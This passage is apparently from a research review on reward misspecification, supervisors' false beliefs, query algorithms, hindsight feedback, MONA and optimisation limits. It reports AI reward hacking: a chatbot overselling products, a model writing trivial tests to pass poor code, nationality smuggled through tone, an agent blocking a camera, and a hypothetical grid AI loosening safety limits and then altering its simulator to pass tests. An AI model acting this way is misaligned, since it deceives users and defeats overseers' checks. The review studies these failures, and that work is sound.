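- A human-sufficient reward is *misspecified* if some policy that is optimal for it under the true dynamics breaks an expectation.
- A policy is *expectation-aligned* if it meets all the expectations under the true dynamics.

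The confident owner thinks slippery ground is stable, so they could easily write a misspecified reward that leaves out the penalty for falling. This reward is human-sufficient because, in the world they imagine, the robot takes the short route and arrives safely. On the real ground, the robot still takes the short route and risks falling into the hole.

If people stated their expectations directly, a full list could be enormous, and they would leave out states they think are impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a robot jumping onto a table.

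### Can one reward work in both models?

Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that for some environments, beliefs and expectations, every human-sufficient reward is misspecified. In their example, an agent can press one of two switches. The left switch leads to an unsafe end state and the right switch to a safe one, but the supervisor believes the opposite, and so will accept only a reward that makes pressing left look best.

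This works if the supervisor can reward only pressing a switch. But suppose they give 1 point for reaching the safe state and 0 for reaching the unsafe one. The best policy is then to press left in the supervisor's model and right in the true one. Each policy reaches the safe state in its own model, so the same reward works in both.

The paper's formal setup excludes this reward only because rewards take the form $r(s, a)$ and the agent can't act in an end state, so being in one earns no reward. If the safe state allowed a single action, such as waiting, the supervisor could reward that. The lack of actions also means that no policy could meet the expectation of reaching the safe state, because the paper calculates visits to a state by adding up the actions taken in it, and a state without actions counts as never visited. In the paper's experiments, rewards depend only on the state, and such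 rewards are enough to solve the two-switch problem.

The theorem is still true. It holds trivially when the AI can't meet an expectation at all, since no reward can change that. In a more interesting case, a robot patrols a kitchen and a hall indefinitely, and the supervisor expects it to spend between 40% and 60% of its time in each. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it can do this by changing rooms at every step. One switch always sends it to the kitchen and the other to the hall, but the supervisor again has them reversed.

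Let $k_L$ be the reward for pressing left in the kitchen, $h_R$ the reward for pressing right in the hall, and so on. The supervisor thinks left leads to the kitchen and right to the hall. For the robot to keep alternating in their model, changing rooms must be better than staying, in both rooms:

$$k_R + \gamma V_H > k_L + \gamma V_K, \qquad h_L + \gamma V_K > h_R + \gamma V_H$$

where $V_K$ and $V_H$ are the values of being in the kitchen and the hall. Adding the two inequalities cancels the values and leaves $k_R + h_L > k_L + h_R$. In the true model the switches trade places, so the same steps give $k_L + h_R > k_R + h_L$. These can't both be true, so no reward of the form $r(s,a)$ works in both models, although the robot could meet the expectations in either.

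A reward for each change of room would work in both models, but $r(s,a)$ can't express it unless the state includes the robot's previous room. So Mechergui and Sreedharan go too far when they conclude that it no longer makes sense to talk about a true reward function. Their result depends on what the reward can refer to. A reward for actions depends on the supervisor's beliefs about what those actions do. Rewarding outcomes instead can avoid this if the states describe whatever the supervisor cares about.

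Many researchers assume that one reward is enough. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, quote a standard textbook's "reward hypothesis" that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture everything we mean by goals. Marklund and Van Roy's first axiom similarly gives each person a reward function that ranks possible futures, whatever dynamics produce them. Their reward describes what someone wants, while Mechergui and Sreedharan study a reward that someone writes as an instruction because of what they think it will lead to. The two views can be reconciled, since a person with stable wants can still write a bad instruction.

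A disadvantage of expectations is that, unlike rewards, they don't represent trade-offs. An owner who expects the robot to arrive dry may still prefer a wet robot to a 500-step detour, but "never enter the puddle" rules out the route through the puddle. If the AI can't meet every expectation, it can't work out from the expectations alone which one to give up.

### How the algorithm decides what to ask

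Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm covers simple expectations, in which the AI must reach some states and avoid others. It requires the person's reward and their believed dynamics, which would have to come from a separate method for estimating beliefs, and it assumes that the person expects the AI to follow an optimal policy. It then works as follows:

1. **List the states that no optimal policy visits in the person's model.** Everything the person wants to avoid must be on this list, because otherwise they wouldn't have considered their reward good enough.
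2. **List the states that every optimal policy visits in the person's model.** Everything they want the AI to reach must be on this list.
3. **Plan in the true model.** Look for a policy that avoids every state on the first list and reaches every state on the second.
4. **Ask about conflicts.** If there is no such policy, find the one that comes closest and ask about the states where it falls short: "do I need to avoid this?" or "do I need to visit this?"
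5. **Update the lists and plan again.** Turn the states that the person confirms into firm requirements and drop the others. Stop when a policy fits or when it is clear that none can.

The lists will contain many states the person doesn't care about, but they are more reliable than looking for high and low rewards. People often reward the means to an outcome, and they may give no reward to states they consider inevitable or impossible.

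Each step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. In step 4, the program chooses visit frequencies $x$ that are possible under the true dynamics, and minimises the total shortfall $\sum d$, where

$$x(s_i) - d_i = 0 \ \text{ for states to avoid}, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge 0 \ \text{ for states to reach}, \qquad d \ge 0$$

The constraint for states to reach seems to be a misprint. Neither $x$ nor $d$ can be negative, so it always holds, even for a robot that stays at home. According to the paper's text, $d_j$ should become positive when the AI can't reach a possible goal. This requires a small positive threshold, $x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon$, and the constraint for confirmed goals needs one too. The threshold can't be too large, because discounting reduces the frequency of later visits. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state visited once, at step 20, has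 a frequency of only 0.12.

With this correction, the algorithm can help the confident owner. In this owner's model, the robot always takes the short route, so the hole and the long route's tiles go on the list of states to avoid, and the short route's tiles and the goal go on the list of states to reach. On slippery ground, the robot can't cross the edge without risking the hole. It asks about the hole, and the owner says to avoid it. It learns from further questions that the owner wants it to arrive but doesn't care which tiles it crosses, so it takes the long route. The robot asks at most 12 questions (one each for the hole and the goal, three for the short route's other tiles and seven for the long route's).

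The fearful owner thinks stable ground is slippery, so the robot takes the long route in this owner's model. Because the robot can also take that route on the real ground, the algorithm finds no conflict and stops without asking the owner anything. The owner still loses 4 points on every trip. The algorithm protects people from outcomes they didn't expect, but doesn't look for better outcomes that they wrongly thought the robot couldn't achieve.

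### Results on simulated maps

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm in five kinds of grid world. In Walkway, the robot can use a moving walkway that the person doesn't know about. In the others, the person is wrong about obstacles, doors, terrain or open paths. They compared the algorithm with a modified version of inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence. The table gives averages for the largest maps of each kind.

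| Grid world | Size | Questions asked | Expectations the baseline broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is far fewer than the 121 states on the Walkway map, but still a lot to ask someone who wants a parcel. The computation took under four minutes even on the largest maps. Minimax-regret querying, another method that asks questions, couldn't solve any of the problems within 30 minutes.

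The comparison with the baseline, a version of inverse reward design, isn't very informative. Mechergui and Sreedharan skipped the step that infers which rewards are likely. They gave the baseline a high reward for every state on the list to reach and a negative one for every state on the list to avoid, and it couldn't ask questions. A policy that tries to satisfy two lists full of irrelevant states will naturally break some of the person's real expectations. The results therefore show that asking helps, but not that this way of choosing questions is better than others.

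The algorithm broke no expectations, but the setup guaranteed this because the algorithm had the person's exact model and the simulated answers were always correct. Mechergui and Sreedharan also describe a version for people who may expect suboptimal policies. Its lists include every state that at least one plausible policy avoids or visits, so they would be longer and would probably lead to more questions.

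### When the AI doesn't know what the person believes

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues) relaxes the assumption that the AI knows the person's model, and requires only a set of models that the person might have. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist wants to see the city centre but doesn't say so, because they think the only way to the museum is to cross the river and walk through the centre.

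Tulli and colleagues call a state a *bottleneck* if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. Any state the tourist wants but considers inevitable must be a bottleneck in the tourist's model. Whether a state is a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not how likely they are, so the AI doesn't need to know what probabilities the tourist assumes. Even an infinite set of candidate models reduces to a finite number of cases.

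The AI collects the bottlenecks from all the candidate models and looks for a plan that passes through as many of them as possible. If it can't include them all, it asks the person which ones they want. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should first ask about the bottlenecks that no plan can reach. If the person wants one of those, no plan will satisfy them and the AI can stop asking.

On 8 × 8 mazes, this took 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for asking about every bottleneck. In the Four Rooms environment, both methods took 3.2. Each setting had only three runs, so some of the differences on smaller maps could be due to chance. The method also needs a reasonably narrow set of candidate models. In principle the set can include every possible model, but then nearly any state is a bottleneck in one of them, and the AI has to consider the whole map again.

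### Asking with language models

A language model could also guess the person's goals and ask questions in ordinary words. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, tested this on 500 planning problems. They gave each model the AI's true starting state, the person's mistaken version of it, the person's plan and some of their goals, and asked it to name all the goals. None of the models asked a question before answering, but this may just be because the prompt requested an answer.

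Sikes and Sreedharan then told the models to ask questions, and another language model with access to the true goals replied. An answer counted as correct if it contained every goal and nothing else. In Blocksworld, the success rate of Google's Gemma rose from 13% to 42% with one wording of the prompt and from 11% to 47% with another. But in a domain about planetary rovers, the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen fell from 52% to 37% with the first wording. Across all five domains, the share of Qwen's answers that included a goal the person didn't have rose from 11% to 36%.

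These figures are hard to interpret because the simulated person often listed the goals outright, which left little to infer, and sometimes made false statements about the task. The tested models were small, with about 24 to 27 billion parameters, so the leading models of 2026 may do much better. The experiment does show that a model that gets an answer still has to combine it correctly with the person's plan and beliefs, which a planning algorithm does automatically.

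### Can people answer the questions?

All of these algorithms assume that people can recognise what they want when asked. Tulli and colleagues had 54 people compare a robot that asked about everything with one that asked a single targeted question. The first robot asked 22 questions in one scenario and 5 in the other. Overall, 68.5% of participants said they would buy the robot that asked one question (p = 0.009). This is good evidence that people dislike long questioning, but not that the single question got the right answer.

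Participants' answers matched the ones needed for the best outcome only 68% of the time. If 14 answers each had an independent 68% chance of being correct, all 14 would be correct only about once in 200 attempts. The real mistakes weren't independent. Almost everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong, and 86% got one about visiting a particular station wrong. Participants were playing a role, and they may know their own wishes better than a character's. Even so, the algorithms need a way to handle wrong answers, because one mistaken "no" can remove a protection that the person wanted.

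Asking people to state goals instead of rewards may help less than it seems. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023) assumed that people would find goals much easier to specify. Rani and colleagues tested this by showing 15 people videos of a robot's behaviour and asking them to specify it both as a goal and as a reward. Only 18% of their goals were correct, compared with 47% of their rewards, although most of them found goals easier to specify. Their goals often included facts that were true only partway through, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When new participants saw which facts stopped being true, 73% of their goals and 67% of their rewards were correct.

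These studies were small and the participants weren't misled about the environment, so they don't show how people with false beliefs would do. But they suggest that people asked about their goals will include intermediate steps. The lists in Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm also contain such steps, and asking about one can reintroduce the person's false beliefs. If the robot asks the fearful owner "do I need to avoid the edge?", the owner will say yes because they think the robot will slip, and the algorithm will treat avoiding the edge as a firm requirement.

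The answer is more useful if the question separates the step from its consequences, as in "If the robot never slipped, would you still want it to stay away from the edge?" If the owner says no, they care only about falls, and the AI can rely on its own evidence about the ground. An owner who says yes has another reason, which the AI should respect. None of these studies tested such questions, and some people may find it hard to set their fear aside even hypothetically.

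A missing goal doesn't always point to a false belief. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lists other reasons why a demonstration may leave someone's preferences unclear, including the mental effort of demonstrating and a training environment where a feature rarely matters. An owner who has only used the robot on flat, dry ground may not mention holes because they never came up. In that case the AI can ask about holes directly, without first working out what the owner believes.

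## Judging plans beforehand, judging results afterwards, and limiting optimisation

An owner who answers questions before the robot sets off must rely on a forecast that may be wrong. If they wait until the robot is back, they can judge what happened. But then someone has to bear the consequences, and an AI rewarded for results that look good may learn to make bad results look good. A team can therefore choose when people judge, what they see beforehand, and how strongly the AI optimises what it learns from their judgements.

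### Showing people the consequences first

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tries to give people hindsight without the harm of real consequences, by showing them simulated ones before asking for feedback on a chatbot's advice. A shopper whose chatbot has just said that a television has 8K resolution will be pleased with the chatbot whether or not the claim is true. Training on ratings from the end of the conversation therefore rewards a chatbot for raising expectations.

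They distinguish two values:

$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_H}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)]$$

$U(s)$ is the total reward the user can expect after the conversation if the world is in state $s$. The foresight value uses the user's beliefs, $b_H$, for the probabilities of the states, and the chatbot can change those beliefs by what it tells the user. The hindsight value uses probabilities from a simulator, $P_W$. If the simulator has no access to the conversation, the chatbot can't improve the simulated results of a purchase by describing the product dishonestly. The foresight and hindsight values closely resemble perceived and practical value, respectively, except that the hindsight value uses the simulator in place of the truth.

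The main test was set in an online shop. Each simulated shopper had one firm requirement and three options, whose features only the chatbot could see. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shopper, decided what to buy, simulated the outcome and then chose which of two chatbots had served it better. Liang and colleagues trained smaller models on 10,000 such choices. They scored each interaction −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if the shopper bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable option divided by the price paid.

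With feedback given before the outcome, one model reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its shoppers' average score fell to −0.71. With feedback given after the simulated outcome, the rating was 0.41 and the score was 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of two trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
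|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanting to return the item) | 64% | 23% |

The shoppers' ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so their immediate impressions alone would have been uninformative. The study is good evidence that hindsight feedback makes a chatbot more honest in this kind of shop. It is weaker evidence about other advice, because a single fact settled whether a purchase was suitable, and the chatbot had that fact all along. The evidence is also limited because participants played assigned shoppers and read prepared replies. The training feedback came from a language model, although its choices matched the majority of 30 people in each of ten scenarios.

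Many decisions have consequences that take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if people see $N$ further steps, the consequences they don't see can change the difference between two returns by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 3.1 points after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only consequences that come too late for people to see, and it holds only if what people do see is accurate.

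### When the simulation is wrong

A simulator replaces the person's beliefs about the environment with its own assumptions. If the simulated and real chances of slipping are on opposite sides of 3.8%, the wrong route will get the higher average rating.

Liang and colleagues tested a weaker simulator by replacing the large model with the chatbot's own small one. The purchase score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71. This is encouraging, but scattered mistakes about televisions may largely average out. Mistakes would not average out if a simulator always treated icy edges as stable, and the robot would learn to cross them.

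Even with a perfect simulator, people can misjudge plans if they only compare single outcomes. Suppose the ground is slippery and the owner sees one simulated trip by each route. The short trip ends safely two times in three, and the owner then prefers it 98% of the time under the logistic choice model. When it ends in the hole, they prefer the long trip. Overall, they choose the short route about 65% of the time, so an AI trained directly on which plan wins more often will take it, despite its practical value of −29.3. Average numerical ratings wouldn't have this problem, because each fall would count for its full 100 points. Another solution is to learn a reward for outcomes and let the AI calculate the risks separately.

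The AI may also influence what people see. Keeping the conversation out of the simulator stops a chatbot from improving the simulated result through what it says, but the chatbot can still learn to recommend actions for which the simulator predicts overly good results. Judging real outcomes instead would remove the simulator's errors, but an AI that acts in the world may be able to interfere with the evidence. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that if an evaluator's feedback contains errors that follow a learnable pattern, a robustly capable agent is guaranteed to generalise in an undesirable way. Showing people more of the consequences reduces their errors but rarely removes every pattern in them.

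### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose going back to forecasts, at least for future systems whose strategies people can't follow. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action with the best total of immediate and later reward. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later reward with a person's judgement:

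$$\text{ordinary: } \max_a \big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_T V(s')\big], \qquad \text{MONA: } \max_a \big[r(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big]$$

The approval $r^A$ is how useful an overseer expects the action to be for the rest of the task. The AI can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. It gains nothing from an early step whose only purpose is to make a later trick possible.

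Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three tasks that they designed to tempt an AI to cheat:

- **Writing tests and then code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that it was scored on by running those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on hidden tests.
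- **Reviewing loans.** A model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject it. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the "correct" answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.
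- **Pushing a box past a camera.** An agent in a small grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the task when it saw the box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped.

In the two language-model tasks, both training methods used the same feedback, so the difference in results came from how far ahead each method optimised. The tasks were short and artificial, and the programming model started with an instruction to write bad code so that it had something to learn. The results show that this kind of cheating can arise and that MONA can prevent it, but not how common the cheating is in ordinary training.

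The protection works only if the approval doesn't depend on real consequences. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried running a frozen copy of the model to the end and using its result as the approval. The cheating came back, because the first step learned to pass on nationality in a form the frozen copy could use. Hindsight methods may have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues argue that forecasts, combined with other safeguards, will be safer for superhuman systems.

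Farquhar and colleagues mostly address a different failure from Liang and colleagues. A chatbot that lies to a shopper about a television cheats in a single step, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge MONA can't stop. Hindsight feedback can stop it by showing the shopper what they bought. But an AI that quietly arranges its own evaluation over many steps can undermine hindsight feedback, and MONA removes the incentive to do that.

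### The limits of the overseer's foresight

An agent trained with MONA learns only what the overseer can recognise as useful. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Approval doesn't have to be perfect, though. In the camera task, adding noise to the approval made the agent less reliable, but letting the agent look a few more steps ahead could compensate without leading it to block the camera.

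Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would really obtain after each action, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. They calculate that value under the true dynamics. If an overseer with false beliefs calculates it under $T_H$ instead, the guarantee no longer holds.

Suppose the robot's confident owner wrongly thinks slippery ground is stable, and the edge is the second of the short route's four steps. The owner values the first tile of the short route at 7 and the first tile of the long route at 3, so the robot starts along the short one. The owner values the edge, which comes next, at 8, but the robot's immediate reward for stepping onto it averages −33.7, because it falls a third of the time. The total is −25.7, while turning back gives $-1 + 6 = 5$. The robot turns back, sets off along the short route again for the same reason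 as before, and keeps walking back and forth until someone intervenes.

MONA can correct an overseer's mistakes about what an action does immediately, but not about what it leads to later. If crossing the ice loosened a wheel that came off ten steps later, and the overseer did not foresee this, the robot would cross every time. Ordinary training with the same rewards would eventually teach it to take the long route. MONA is a better choice than ordinary training when the measured reward is unreliable and the overseer's forecasts are sound, and a worse one when the reverse is true.

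Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the overseer get help with forecasting by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market, though traders might notice a trick hidden in the plan and bet on the plan's success without revealing the trick. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the camera result and began to test approval that a model learns from data. A shorter horizon doesn't always reduce risk or reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

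### Correcting the person's picture before they judge

If the overseer's forecasts are the main source of error, the AI could correct them before asking for approval. Researchers in automated planning have studied this since 2017 under the name *model reconciliation*. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) begins with a robot whose best plan looks wrong to a person because the two have different models of the task.

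One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this will think that tucking the arm wastes time. The robot can explain its plan by telling them that moving requires a tucked arm.

Formally, let $\pi^*$ be the robot's plan and $\widehat{\mathcal M}$ the person's model after the explanation. The explanation is *complete* if the plan is now as cheap as any other in that model:

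$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{\mathcal M}) = \min_\pi C(\pi, \widehat{\mathcal M})$$

A program finds the shortest complete explanation by starting from the person's model and changing one fact at a time to match the robot's model, until the robot's plan looks best. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, keeps the requirement that the plan end up optimal in the person's model too.

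People do something similar. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in a follow-up also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, asked 22 people to justify routes through a disaster site to a teammate with an outdated map. Most explanations corrected every difference between the maps. When participants were also asked to use as little information as possible, most gave only the corrections needed to make the route look best. More participants thought such corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient, and many added their own notes.

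An explanation that aims to get a plan accepted can also steer someone. Suppose the robot favours the short route, and the fearful owner doesn't know that the edge is stable, that a new shortcut reduces the long route to 3 steps, or that a gate on the shortcut takes another 5 steps to open. The robot can make the short route look best, at 6 points against 2, by mentioning only the edge. If the owner then heard about the shortcut, they would prefer the long route, which would seem to be worth 7. Hearing about the gate would make them prefer the short route again.

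Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if nothing else in the robot's model could overturn it. To meet that standard here, the robot would have to mention both the edge and the gate. This standard informs the owner better because their agreement no longer depends on what the robot left out. A team could also check whether the AI would have offered the same facts if it had preferred the other route.

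Monotonic explanations can still mislead. The facts in them come from the robot's model, so if the robot is wrong about the ice, a successful explanation makes the owner wrong too and is likely to change their feedback, as in the cookie trial. Explanations can also reveal the robot's goal. Someone who understands that the robot is minimising steps may agree that its plan is optimal for that goal and still want something else.

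The 2017 method also assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person can plan as well as the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic, since few people would want to write out everything they believe about a household. Instead, it uses a language model to infer the relevant difference between the person's model and the robot's from the person's question. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) does not assume that the robot is right, and uses conversation to correct either party's model.

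### When people understand the environment better

People will often be right where the AI is wrong, especially if the AI learned its model of the environment from limited data. When the model is wrong, a planner tends to exploit its errors. *RENEW* repairs such a model using people's judgements of which of two imagined clips looks more physically realistic.

The method scores each clip by how likely the learned dynamics $\hat T$ make it:

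$$\ell(h) = \sum_t \log \hat T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad P(h \text{ looks more realistic than } h') = \sigma\big(\ell(h) - \ell(h')\big)$$

It then adjusts $\hat T$ to fit the answers. To save effort, it trains several copies of the model and asks mainly about situations where they disagree. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the situations were chosen at random. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, targeted questions improved the model, while random ones made it worse.

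These answers came from a program that knew the true dynamics, so the results don't show how well people would do. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn an environment from nothing. Models trained from scratch on untargeted questions needed about a million answers to match a model trained on 1,000 recorded moves.

The formula also causes difficulties with rare dangers. For two possible results of the same move, it reduces to

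$$P(\text{choose "slips"}) = \frac{\hat T(\text{slips})}{\hat T(\text{slips}) + \hat T(\text{stays up})}$$

Suppose the robot slips on ice a third of the time. The model learns this rate only if people pick the slip as more realistic in a third of comparisons. If they sensibly pick the likelier result every time, the model learns that the robot never slips. Judgements of plausibility are therefore better for teaching the model that walls are solid than for teaching it how often the robot slips, and *RENEW* targets only obvious violations. To estimate the chance of a slip, the robot would do better to ask people for a number or test the ground.

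### How hard to optimise a doubtful objective

The objective may still be wrong, so the team has to decide how much optimisation to allow. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study an AI that maximises a fixed score for outcomes, $\hat r$, while people's true scores are $r^*$. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable AI will do worse than one that knows nothing unless $\hat r$ contains a great deal of information about $r^*$.

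Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of ignorance. In the first, a robot with random settings will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. $V_0$ is the best average result, by people's true scores, that an AI can achieve without information about the environment or what people want. In the second, a highly capable robot that pursues an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. $\bar V$ is the best average result from that kind of optimisation, and $\bar\sigma$ is its standard deviation. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its average falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which lies between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$. The threshold can be close to $V_0$, so "catastrophic" can include results only slightly worse than doing nothing useful.

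To stay above the threshold, the information that $\hat r$ carries about $r^*$ must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \ge \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\Big)$$

The second factor measures the gap between two coins with those chances of landing heads, and grows as safe outcomes become rarer. For each outcome, there is a chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest of these chances. The designer writes the objective without knowing which outcomes will be attainable, so when $p_{\text{att}}$ is low, the objective needs to allow for many outcomes. Similarly, if each item on a shopping list is in stock one time in a thousand, the list needs about a thousand alternatives.

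How alarming the theorem's bound is depends on the numbers. Suppose $V^\dagger$ is 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01 and $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million. The second factor is about 2.3 bits, so the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes. That is a lot for someone answering one yes-or-no question at a time, but hardly impossible. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, suggesting that specifying one future of a company's software might take terabytes and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of such futures.

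Several of its conditions are doubtful:

- **Outcomes have independent scores.** Knowing that people dislike one blackout would then reveal nothing about how they feel about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that have the same score, but argue that the groups will be about as hard to attain as single outcomes. That follows if the outcomes in a group are all attainable or all unattainable together. A broad group such as "the power stays on" might be attainable nearly everywhere, and the required information would then shrink to a few bits.
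- **What people want is independent of what is attainable.** People often form their wishes around things they have seen happen.
- **The designer fixes the objective in advance.** Given what people want, the objective can't reflect anything else about the environment. This excludes a designer who knows where the ice is and adjusts the reward accordingly.
- **The AI fully maximises the objective.** Most systems stop training early and then run with fixed settings. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe.

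The theorem applies even if nobody holds a false belief, because a designer who can't tell the AI enough faces the same problem. In one hypothetical example, an AI runs software for a power grid and loses points for outages. Safety shutdowns cause most outages, so the AI loosens the safety limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

### Stopping at the right point

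A less capable optimiser may do better. Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that balances its score against staying close to a harmless starting policy $P_0$:

$$\max_P\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\text{score}] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The solution multiplies each plan's starting probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation. Developers often constrain language models similarly, by penalising them for moving too far from their starting model.

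Suppose a robot initially stays at home 50% of the time, takes the long route 49.9% of the time and takes the short route 0.1% of the time. The ground is slippery, but the confident owner scores the short route 6, the long route 2 and staying at home 0.

| $\lambda$ | Chance of the short route | Average practical value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.7% | 1.17 |
| 1 | 8.8% | −0.97 |
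| 2 | 85% | −24.8 |

A little optimisation helps because it gets the robot out of the house, but more leads the robot to exploit the owner's mistake. Marklund and colleagues' general result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is that however little information the objective may contain, some objective within that limit beats $V_0$ for some value of $\lambda$. The result requires that some of the equally promising starting policies turn out better than others.

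It doesn't show which $\lambda$ to choose, or that the objective a team already has is one of the good ones. The gain may also be small, since the best setting in the table is worth about 1.2 points, while always taking the long route would be worth 2. Monitoring may not catch the problem in time, because at $\lambda = 0.4$ the robot falls only about once in 440 occasions. Staying close to old habits is only a rough guide to safety because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, distance from those habits doesn't directly measure how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise.

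### An AI that keeps asking

Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could instead keep learning what people want while it acts. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but there is reason to expect the AI to need less information, because a designer who writes the objective in advance has to cover many outcomes that will turn out to be impossible, while an AI that first finds out which outcomes are attainable can ask only about those. In the paper's simplest example, outcomes fall into $1/p_{\text{att}}$ groups and only one group is attainable, so asking later would remove the large first factor. This works only if the AI asks before doing anything irreversible and people can judge the outcomes it describes.

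*Assistance games* make this idea precise. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces them to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. A person and an AI act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows its details. The AI starts with a set of possible goals and treats everything the person does as evidence about which is right.

Suppose a robot knows that the ground is stable but thinks there is a 50% chance that seeing it on the edge would bother its owner by 20 points. The short route is then worth $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-14) = -4$ on average, against 2 for the long one. If the robot asks first, it can expect $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 2 = 4$, so asking is worth up to 2 points more than taking the long route. The robot asks because it is unsure and shares the owner's interests, so it needs no separate rule telling it to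 ask.

False beliefs can spoil this. The fearful owner doesn't dislike the edge, but tells the robot to stay away from it because they wrongly believe the robot might slip. The formal game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has one set of dynamics for both players, and both know how likely each goal was at the start. A robot that relies on such a model will assume that the owner knows the ground is stable, and will conclude that they dislike the edge. Once it is certain of this, it stops asking, and the owner loses 4 points on every trip. To avoid this, the robot has to remain unsure about the owner's beliefs as well as their goals, which makes each answer harder to interpret.

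*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an AI in an assistance game assumes a person has a utility function and is uncertain only about which one. An owner with no settled view about delay and risk might answer differently each time they are asked, and the AI would treat the answers as noisy evidence of a fixed preference.

Assistance games are also hard to solve. Earlier work used around ten or fewer possible goals, while *AssistanceZero* handles about $10^{400}$ in a building game similar to Minecraft. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a version in which the person's private goals change over time. Both approaches still require a correct model of how people's actions relate to their goals.

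Leading language models don't yet do this well by themselves. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) tested eight of them on tasks where the instruction left out part of what the person wanted, but other evidence could supply it. Their success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with a full specification. Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence improved their scores by 16 to 34 points over following it literally. Feedback about consequences over four attempts didn't close the gap either. Agents often fixed the reported case but missed the rule behind it.
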